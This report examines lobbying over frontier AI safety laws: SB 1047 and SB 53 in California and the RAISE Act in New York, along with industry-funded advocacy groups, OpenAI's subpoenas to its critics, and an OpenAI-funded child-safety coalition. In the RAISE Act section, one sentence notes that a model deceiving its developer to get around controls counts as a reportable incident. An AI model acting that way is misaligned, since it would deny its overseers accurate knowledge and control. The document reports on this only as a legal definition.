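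The Bull Moose Project's figure of $5.9 billion for the network's spending is a poor measure of AI lobbying. Its report says about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total, went to candidates, groups that hide their donors and AI safety organisations combined. Federal lobbying would be a tiny part of that. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's presentation of the figures deceptive.

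Other critics point to Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Space Daily reported. That would mean Anthropic wanted rules because they would hurt its competitors. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extended the charge to organisations that warn about AI's harms. But "allies" could include a donor who likes Anthropic and funds a group without the company having any say in what the group does. Calvin's attack on Anthropic's bill is evidence that Encode, at least, doesn't take instructions from the company.

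Safety groups have also been accused of coordinating in Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* found that Encode and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. The Secure AI Project replied that it supports legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly wants guardrails on AI. The timing suggests that the groups worked together, as coalitions on every side do, but it doesn't show who paid for the work.

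### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit brought against it by Elon Musk, one of its founders, to seek information about its critics' funding. It subpoenaed small non-profits that had criticized its move toward a for-profit structure, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded the advocacy groups and whether those backers held stakes in its competitors. The article also reports a narrower reason from Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, who said Encode had sided with Musk early on and so had become part of the wider case. Kwon added that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure.

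OpenAI demanded much more than information about Musk's money. In an account in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his door at dinnertime with a subpoena for all his private communications about SB 53. The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, each received a 15-page subpoena. According to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, OpenAI asked the group to list every source of funding, including when each donor gave and how much.

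In its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether he had paid a group that took his side. It is much harder to see why the lawsuit required Calvin's messages about a state bill. Calvin believed OpenAI was using the case to intimidate its critics.

The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called any suggestion that it had motives other than transparency and responsible development "false and a distraction". The Decoder's account contained only weak evidence of a link to Musk. OpenAI suspected one because a company called Tesla Place, LLC owned the house where CANI's chair lived, but the couple behind the company said they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. None of these accounts identifies a payment from a competitor to any of the groups.

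### Which donors are public

O'Leary's question was still fair, because the answer often isn't in the public record. Congress.wiki lists Encode as a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to publish its donors. The Secure AI Project doesn't publicly disclose its donors either. ARI's tax return for 2023, which Siviq reproduces, shows about $500,000 in contributions. A year later ARI was spending almost half that on lobbying in a single quarter, so its income had probably grown substantially.

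Encode's and ARI's lobbying reports list no affiliated organisations, but a foundation that gives general support and leaves the strategy to the group would not have to be listed.

By the standard this reference applies to industry groups, some safety groups, including the political group Public First Action, disclose less than NetChoice, whose large backers name it on their own lists. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that Public First Action does not disclose its donors, and that Anthropic's gift is public because Anthropic announced it. Keeping donors private does not by itself make any of these organisations a front group, because one that openly campaigns for AI safety rules may have donors who want those rules.

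The accusation is easier to check when the alleged funder is a billionaire's foundation, which has to list its grants, than when it is a company, which does not. If a rival AI developer had paid one of OpenAI's critics, a subpoena would have been one of the few ways to find out.

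## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Federal lobbying reports omit the filer's position on a bill, but committee staff in California's legislature publish analyses that list each bill's registered supporters and opponents. These lists show who took sides on two frontier AI safety bills by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

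### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. That was roughly ten times as much computing as any model had used at the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The official analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the final version would have required a developer to:

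- secure the model against hackers, write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down, all before training;
- assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

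The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers who broke these rules. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and begun planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Senator Wiener's office called it a "light touch" measure that wrote the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law.

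### Who took a position

In California, outside groups often sponsor a bill, which means they propose it or campaign for it alongside its author. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for its hearing on 2 July 2024 has the fullest list of positions on the bill, with 47 supporting organisations and roughly 170 opponents once duplicates are removed.

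| Group | In favour | Opposed or critical |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Imbue, Elicit and other small companies | IBM; Google ("oppose unless amended"); Meta ("concerns") |
| Investors | Lionheart Ventures, Mythos Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| Trade associations | None | California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and others |
| Universities and students | Chapman University; AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT | None |
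| Unions | SEIU California; a district council of the Iron Workers | None |
| Safety groups | The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research | None |

Most of the opponents were startups, and they joined late. The analysis for the 18 June hearing listed 19 opponents, nearly all of them business associations. Two weeks later the list was about nine times as long, and it included a letter that the startup investor Y Combinator had written on behalf of dozens of AI companies. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that the investors had activated a network of companies, and that the resulting campaign looked out of proportion to public opinion. Klein supported the bill, but the dates fit his account. The startups may well have agreed with the letter, but listing them individually makes it look as if a hundred companies decided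 separately to oppose the bill, when one investor had organized the campaign.

The list also hides some of the most important positions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear on it. The Senate's final list, from October 2024, omits Google, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz too, so a reader who checked only that list would find none of the leading AI developers on either side. Yet CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* notes that most of the companies the bill would have covered, including OpenAI, had major reservations. TechNet and CCIA, which both Google and Meta named on their 2025 membership lists, opposed the bill outright. (The final list has at least one puzzle of its own: the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce is on both sides.)

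The most prominent academic support for SB 1047 was the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" of AI.

### What the lobbying filings add

California's lobbying filings name bills, but their spending totals cover everything the filer lobbied on. CalMatters (2025) put spending on lobbying the state government at about $540 million in 2024, up from $485 million in 2023. Nearly $168 million of that was spent in the third quarter, a record according to CalMatters (2024). The final votes on SB 1047 and the governor's veto came in the same quarter.

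Google reported spending $10.7 million in those three months, its highest quarterly total ever in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). The total doesn't show how much Google spent fighting SB 1047, because the company was also fighting AB 886, which would have made technology platforms pay news outlets. LAist linked the record sum to AB 886 and a similar bill. Google paid two groups that spent almost all their money that quarter on advertising firms, and the groups' budgets grew to hundreds of times their spring levels.

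Amazon spent more than $918,000 in the quarter and Meta nearly $366,000. The news bills would have cost both companies money too, so these totals are no better a measure of spending on SB 1047. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* says OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, and names it with Google, Meta and Microsoft in describing the industry's lobbying against AI bills.

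Finding everyone who reported lobbying on SB 1047 is difficult. California Target Book, which matches filings to bills, warns that the filings give a bill's number but not its legislative session, so a search can return an older bill with the same number. Its table also shows that TechEquity Collaborative, which supported SB 1047, listed the bill in its report for January to March 2025, months after Newsom vetoed it. TechEquity may have carried over an old list, as the American Security Fund's lobbying firm seems to have done in Washington.

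### Which requests reached the text

The Assembly amended SB 1047 in June, July and August 2024. This table compares some of the main requests and objections with the later text.

| Request or objection | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an exemption that developers could not use | CalChamber | Exemption abolished in June |
| Limit the shutdown duty to models a developer controls | CalChamber | Adopted in June |
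| Strengthen whistleblower protections | Q8 Empowering Change, a non-profit | Adopted in July |
| Remove criminal penalties | CalChamber | Perjury clause removed in August |
| Drop the vague "reasonable assurance" standard | CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and others | Changed to "reasonable care" in August |
| Regulate high-risk uses instead of models | Business Software Alliance, CalChamber | Not adopted |
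| Exempt health care from the shutdown duty | California Life Sciences, an industry group | Not adopted |
| Let injured individuals sue | Oakland Privacy, Q8 Empowering Change | Not adopted |
| Leave regulation to the federal government | OpenAI, US Chamber of Commerce | Not adopted |

The first row shows why "adopted" can mislead. Under the early text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining, before training a model, that it would not have dangerous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint and called the exemption confusing. It then made the bill stricter by removing the exemption, so that every covered model would be subject to the duties.

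CalChamber had more success on the shutdown requirement, which the committee limited to copies of a model that the developer controls. Developers who release a model openly can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. But in the same round of amendments, the committee made outside audits compulsory from 2028, replacing an optional scheme for accrediting auditors.

The biggest changes came in the version of 19 August, after the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee. That version removed the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office that would have reviewed developers' yearly safety certifications. Instead of certifying compliance under penalty of perjury, developers would send a statement to the attorney general. The release ban now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "will" cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, rather than that it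 "can cause or enable" one. But the first audits would now come in 2026 instead of 2028. According to the Senate's analysis, the Assembly amendments as a whole "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers".

The evidence of influence on this version is strongest for Anthropic. In a letter to the Appropriations chair on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered its support if the committee amended the bill. Its requests included removing the Frontier Model Division and limiting the state's ability to sue before any harm had occurred. The August text dropped the division and partly met the request on lawsuits. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original", with many of the company's amendments adopted and many not. It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but said it was not certain.

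Even here, lobbying may not be the whole explanation, because the committee also had budget reasons to make two of the changes that developers wanted. Appropriations committees look at what a bill will cost, and California had a large deficit. State officials expected the division and its board to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the Senate's fiscal staff had warned that new perjury cases could add to counties' jail costs.

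The other developers' requests are harder to trace. OpenAI mainly argued, ThePrint reported, that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty. No amendment to a state bill could have met the first point. Meta warned Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable for AI development, but did not request specific wording in that warning. Google's "oppose unless amended" position implies that it wanted changes, but the Judiciary Committee's staff attributed the opponents' amendments in their summary only to the Business Software Alliance and the Abundance Institute, a think tank.

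The letters quoted in these analyses can also be out of date. The analysis of the 22 August version still quotes CalChamber warning of "potential criminal liability", in the same words as in June, although that version no longer contained the perjury clause.

Narrowing the bill did not reduce the opposition to it. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, then passed the much weaker Assembly version by 30 to 9 on 29 August. Of the nine senators who voted no, two had voted yes in May and six had not voted then. In a letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems". In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and asked for a veto.

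### The veto message and the opponents' arguments

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about AI systems that could keep pace with the technology.

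The second objection closely matches what the trade associations had said. The Business Software Alliance wanted the bill to focus on high-risk uses, and CalChamber complained that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Newsom also shared the opponents' worry about innovation.

Newsom's and Y Combinator's objections about size only partly match. Y Combinator had called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and doubted that it would capture a model's risks. But Newsom's concern about small models points towards covering more developers, possibly including Y Combinator's own startups. The bill partly answered his call for adaptability by letting the state revise the computing threshold from 2027, but regulators could not change the $100 million minimum. A dangerous model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted.

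Newsom rejected the argument for leaving AI regulation to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His veto message did not mention several of the opponents' main complaints, including liability for other people's misuse of a model, the shutdown requirement and the effect on open models.

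The overlap on high-risk uses is consistent with successful lobbying, but regulating AI by its uses was already a common idea, and Newsom could have reached the same view without any lobbyist. Records of his office's meetings or drafts of the veto message might help to show whether lobbying influenced him, but the message alone can't, because a governor may not publish all his reasons. CalChamber (2024) thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill for doing both too little and too much.

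### SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, led the group. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices. It also favoured incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation of models, but did not endorse any bill.

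Early in 2025, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In July, a few weeks after the report came out, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and said he was following the report's recommendations. The timing supports his account. But SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, so the report's main contribution may have been to give these ideas the backing of experts the governor had chosen.

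| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
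| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Checks on computing customers | Yes | No |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's penalties are also lower, at up to $1 million per violation. Under the July 2024 text of SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The maximum would have been about $10 million even for the cheapest covered model.

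The July 2025 version of SB 53 would again have required audits, starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them shortly before the final votes. On this point the law is weaker than the experts' report, which had favoured outside evaluation.

The large developers were much friendlier to SB 53 than to SB 1047. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, called SB 53 a "solid path" towards thoughtful regulation and urged the legislature to pass it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but said it did not oppose SB 53. Meta, which had raised "concerns" about SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. CalChamber and TechNet opposed both bills.

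Cuéllar later agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. The appointment came after the report and is not evidence of bias in it, but readers may want to know about the connection.

State filings give little idea of how hard anyone lobbied on SB 53. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying for the first half of 2025, while CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. All four were also lobbying on two bills about AI companion chatbots, SB 243 and AB 1064, and on many other technology bills. The figures also stop at the end of June, before Wiener added the safety duties to SB 53, so they exclude any spending on the version that became law.

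### Why the outcomes differed

The differences between SB 1047 and SB 53 don't fit well with the obvious explanation that Wiener fixed what Newsom had objected to. SB 53 still uses the 10^26 threshold, still puts most of its duties on the largest developers, and still doesn't take into account whether a model is making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Most of the dropped provisions were those that made SB 1047 demanding for developers, such as the release ban, the audits and the shutdown duty. Newsom had not singled out any of these in his veto message.

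Another explanation fits Newsom's stated reasons better. A size threshold does less harm if the duties attached to it are light, and a law that makes developers publish information could produce the evidence he had asked for. When he signed SB 53, he also had the experts' report, and Congress had still not passed its own safety law, although some members had tried to block state AI laws that summer. The developers' support or neutrality probably made signing easier too. All of these changed between the two bills, so comparing the bills can't show how much any one of them mattered.

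TechNet opposed both bills, so a success rate like its own would count SB 1047's veto as a win and SB 53's passage as a loss. The two bills had similar aims and affected much the same industry, but SB 53 requires far less. It has no release ban, audits or shutdown duty, and its maximum fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

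## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier AI safety bill, on 12 June 2025, when California's SB 53 still contained no safety duties. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on the condition that the legislature replace nearly all of it in 2026 with text based on SB 53.

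New Yorkers call this kind of deal a chapter amendment. The governor can leave a bill unsigned until the end of the year, then offer to sign it in return for changes that both chambers pass in the next session. As the San Francisco Public Press pointed out, the negotiations aren't public, and the delay gave the industry six more months to lobby on a bill it had failed to stop.

### The bill and the law

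The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The act defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

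On 9 December, Hochul's office sent the bill back with the whole text crossed out. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* and Dayen's article in The American Prospect describe the replacement, based on accounts from people who had read it. In the table, the replacement appears between the original bill and the final law, whose text comes from the New York State Senate (2026).

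| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the proposal |
| Safety plan | Publish protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, and put safeguards in place | Publish a framework describing the general approach | Publish and follow a framework describing "in detail" how the company handles the risks |
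| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or sooner if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

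The version in the last column is a little stronger than the one in the middle column because the sponsors won back some of what they had lost. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), this included the 72-hour deadline, the words "in detail" and the new office's broader authority.

But the deadline now applies to fewer incidents. Under the June bill, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The law requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts as an incident if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. Apart from that exception, the Public Press was right to conclude that companies have to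 report only after harm has occurred.

The revenue test exempts some developers from the main duties. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cited Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be training large models without selling anything, as an example of a company the June bill would have covered. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the law's section on the attorney general's penalties mentions only large developers.

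Hochul's text also removed a clause on distilled models that was meant to reach companies like DeepSeek. One of Lapowsky's sources said the removal "let China off the hook". The clause was narrower than that suggests, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models.

The law goes further than the bill in a few places. Large developers must register every two years, and privately held ones must name anyone who owns 5 percent or more. All large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models to the new office, normally every three months. They also pay for the office, which can add reporting requirements by regulation. These provisions give the state more information, but none of them stops a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests.

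According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, the Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly followed on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, so the stricter text was apparently formally in force for eight days before the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

Since then the changes have been administrative. The new office got its first full-time employee in September, when Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). SB 1047 had included a similar shutdown requirement. The office opened registration on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law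 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Who lobbied

Organisations spent a record $384.8 million lobbying New York's state and city governments in 2025, City & State (2026) reported. How much of that concerned the RAISE Act is unknown. Filers have to list bill numbers but not whether they support or oppose each bill, a requirement that Reinvent Albany (2026), a group that campaigns for open government, was still trying to get passed in spring 2026. The positions below therefore come mostly from letters and press reports.

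- Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Ron Conway, another technology investor, had opposed the bill for months.
- Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).
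- Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported. By then the legislature had passed the bill and only Hochul's decision was left.
- NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul for a veto.
- Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade association, wanted the bill to look more like California's law.
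- The American Innovators Network and the AI Alliance opposed the bill and advertised against it.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) attacked the industry's "scorched-earth campaign" and publicized a letter in which more than 150 parents urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. Transformer also listed labor groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's supporters.

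The Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators backed the bill, while opponents of SB 1047 in California had outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. Much of the industry's campaign in New York targeted the governor and started after the legislature had finished, so the letters don't show that the industry cared less about New York.

### The American Innovators Network

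The American Innovators Network launched on 2 April 2025 to represent "Little Tech", meaning startups. Its executive director, Vanessa Day, formerly advised House Speaker Paul Ryan, according to Axios (2025). The network named its founding partners as Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and three technology companies (Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph). A later list adds Scale AI. Neither list includes the amount each partner paid.

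City & State (2025) reported that the network sent legislators a memo of opposition in June. Transformer found in state records that the network had also signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for work in New York that year. In one contract, the firm J Strategies agreed to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. A federal lobbying report would not have shown the memo, the contracts or the work they covered.

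The network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act after late June, and people saw them more than 6 million times. It spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook ads between June and early August. Some of the Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Transformer put the network's total spending against AI regulation in the state at $300,000 or more. The separate amounts add up to over $365,000, so Transformer may have adjusted for contracts that also paid for ads. Some of the money went toward fighting other bills.

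American Innovators Network's campaign page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, warned New Yorkers that early-stage companies "could be forced to shut down" by the bill. The bill placed no duties on companies that had spent less than $100 million on training frontier models. It could therefore shut such companies down only indirectly, for instance if a large developer stopped offering a model they relied on, but the page doesn't make that argument.

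Whether the network was a front group is debatable. It names its partners on its website, on a page marked as paid for by the network. But a voter who saw only that label would not have learned that two of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley backed it.

### The AI Alliance and its universities

Many of the AI Alliance's members are not businesses. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) listed Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle and Hugging Face among its members, along with New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame and the engineering schools of Penn and Yale.

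From 23 November 2025, the alliance ran ads on Meta's platforms titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". They cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign. Northeastern replied but did not comment in time for publication, and the others did not respond.

They may have been aware despite their silence, though Field treats their involvement as inadvertent. In its June letter to legislative leaders, the alliance claimed to speak for "academic experts" among others, but only the AI Alliance Association signed it. Field described the alliance as a non-profit partnered with a trade association, so a university might have joined for the research projects without having any say in the lobbying. It is also unclear which members' money paid for the ads.

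### How far lobbying explains the rewrite

The sponsors blamed the industry. Gounardes told the Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendment. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC Leading the Future had scared Hochul by attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. The PAC's first ad against him came out the same week as her proposal, so the ad is unlikely to have prompted a complete rewrite, though the PAC had made its plans known in November.

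Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Conway and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, helped with another in San Francisco. Some of Dayen's sources thought she had held on to the bill to get as much as possible from each side. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions."

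Hochul justified the changes in her approval memo by saying the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This explains some of the rewrite, since the bill's "unreasonable risk" standard was vague and the law lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover. It doesn't explain cutting the penalties by 90 percent or replacing one precise threshold with another.

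Consistency with California explains more of the changes. Gounardes said Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". By December, California's SB 53 was law, and companies already subject to it could comply with a near-copy at little extra cost. But as Lapowsky noted, a near-copy adds little, because the large developers already had those duties in California. The main gain was that New York's attorney general could punish them too.

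This table compares the main changes with the requests and complaints on record.

| Change | Who had asked for it or complained |
|---|---|
| Outside audits dropped before the bill passed | Industry refused to accept them, according to Bores |
| SB 53 used as the base | Tech:NYC, AI companies and startups |
| A set list of topics for safety plans | The AI Alliance had objected to vague standards |
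| Distillation clause removed | The AI Alliance had objected to duties on AI derived from frontier models |
| Lower penalties | The American Innovators Network had complained of "major penalties" |
| Release ban removed | No specific request known |
| Theft of weights reportable only after injury | No specific request known |

The first row comes from Bores's comments in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. A December summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still listed a yearly audit, but the text that passed has none. Bores showed drafts of the bill to the leading AI companies in 2024. He told Transformer that some of them offered "very substantive engagement", while California venture capital groups declined to propose real edits.

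The request to use California's text is the best documented. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups had been urging this, and a Tech:NYC representative had told the New York Times the same shortly before Hochul's proposal. Most of the other changes came with that text, including the two that nobody is known to have requested. California's legislature had already weakened SB 53 after industry complaints, so lobbyists there may have shaped New York's law without mentioning New York.

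Still, Hochul went further than at least one of the lobbyists wanted. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, but Hochul disregarded this preference in her proposal. Tech:NYC says that during its 2025 lobby day it met her deputy secretary for finance and technology, one of her lawyers and both of the bill's sponsors. The only topic it mentions from the meeting with her staff is how to foster the tech industry.

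There is less evidence that the AI Alliance influenced the bill. The AI Alliance (2025) sent its letter on 10 June, a day after the bill's last amendment and two days before the vote, so the letter can't have affected the June text. Hochul's version, six months later, met two of the Alliance's complaints but kept the 10^26 threshold, which the Alliance had called arbitrary. Copying California's SB 53, which has no distillation clause and sets out what a framework must cover, would have produced both changes without the letter.

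The groups that wanted a veto did not get one. Berman and Oberfield also count the 15-day deadline as a defeat for the industry. After the signing, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but complained about a growing patchwork of state laws. Tech:NYC (2025) was happier and called the alignment with California "a positive step".

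## The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition and other groups with a hidden sponsor

The universities in the AI Alliance may not have known about its ads against the RAISE Act. In California, some members of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a child safety group, did not know who was paying for it. The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reported on 1 April 2026 that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder.

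The coalition promoted rules on children's use of chatbots, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. But its methods would work just as well for or against a frontier AI safety rule, and the case is unusually well documented.

### Two ballot initiatives become one

In October 2025, California Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on AI companion chatbots that the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then filed a ballot initiative with similar provisions, which would go to a public vote if enough Californians signed it.

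On 5 December, the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed a rival initiative on OpenAI's behalf, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. It largely repeated a law that Newsom had already signed, CalMatters reported. Under the terms of both initiatives, if voters approved both, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one.

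The two sides merged their proposals five weeks later. Hiltachk's law firm filed the combined text on 8 January 2026, and Common Sense Media (2026) announced it jointly with OpenAI the next day. The announcement named Common Sense as the author, but the state's records list the text as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, and the lawyer's cover letter names no client.

The filed text of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026) would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. Common Sense gave up two of its original proposals, a ban on student smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

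Other child safety advocates objected to the compromise. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California argued that the measure covered only "severe harms" and so ignored mental and emotional distress. The measure did limit its definition of severe harms to significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, and the companies' risk assessments depended on that definition. But separate clauses dealt with emotional dependence and content that encourages eating disorders, so the measure did not ignore psychological harm altogether.

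John Bennett of CITED also complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without its usual allies, and that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature. (CalMatters called it a constitutional amendment, but the text changes an ordinary statute.)

### How the coalition recruited its members

*OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) summarizes the Standard's findings in detail. Zukas writes for a company that sells privacy software and is openly hostile to OpenAI, so his factual details are more useful than his conclusions.

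Three OpenAI lawyers formed a political action committee on 8 January, the day OpenAI filed the combined text. The company pledged $10 million to promote the measure. In February, emails to child safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in a legally required disclosure, in small print on an attached flyer.

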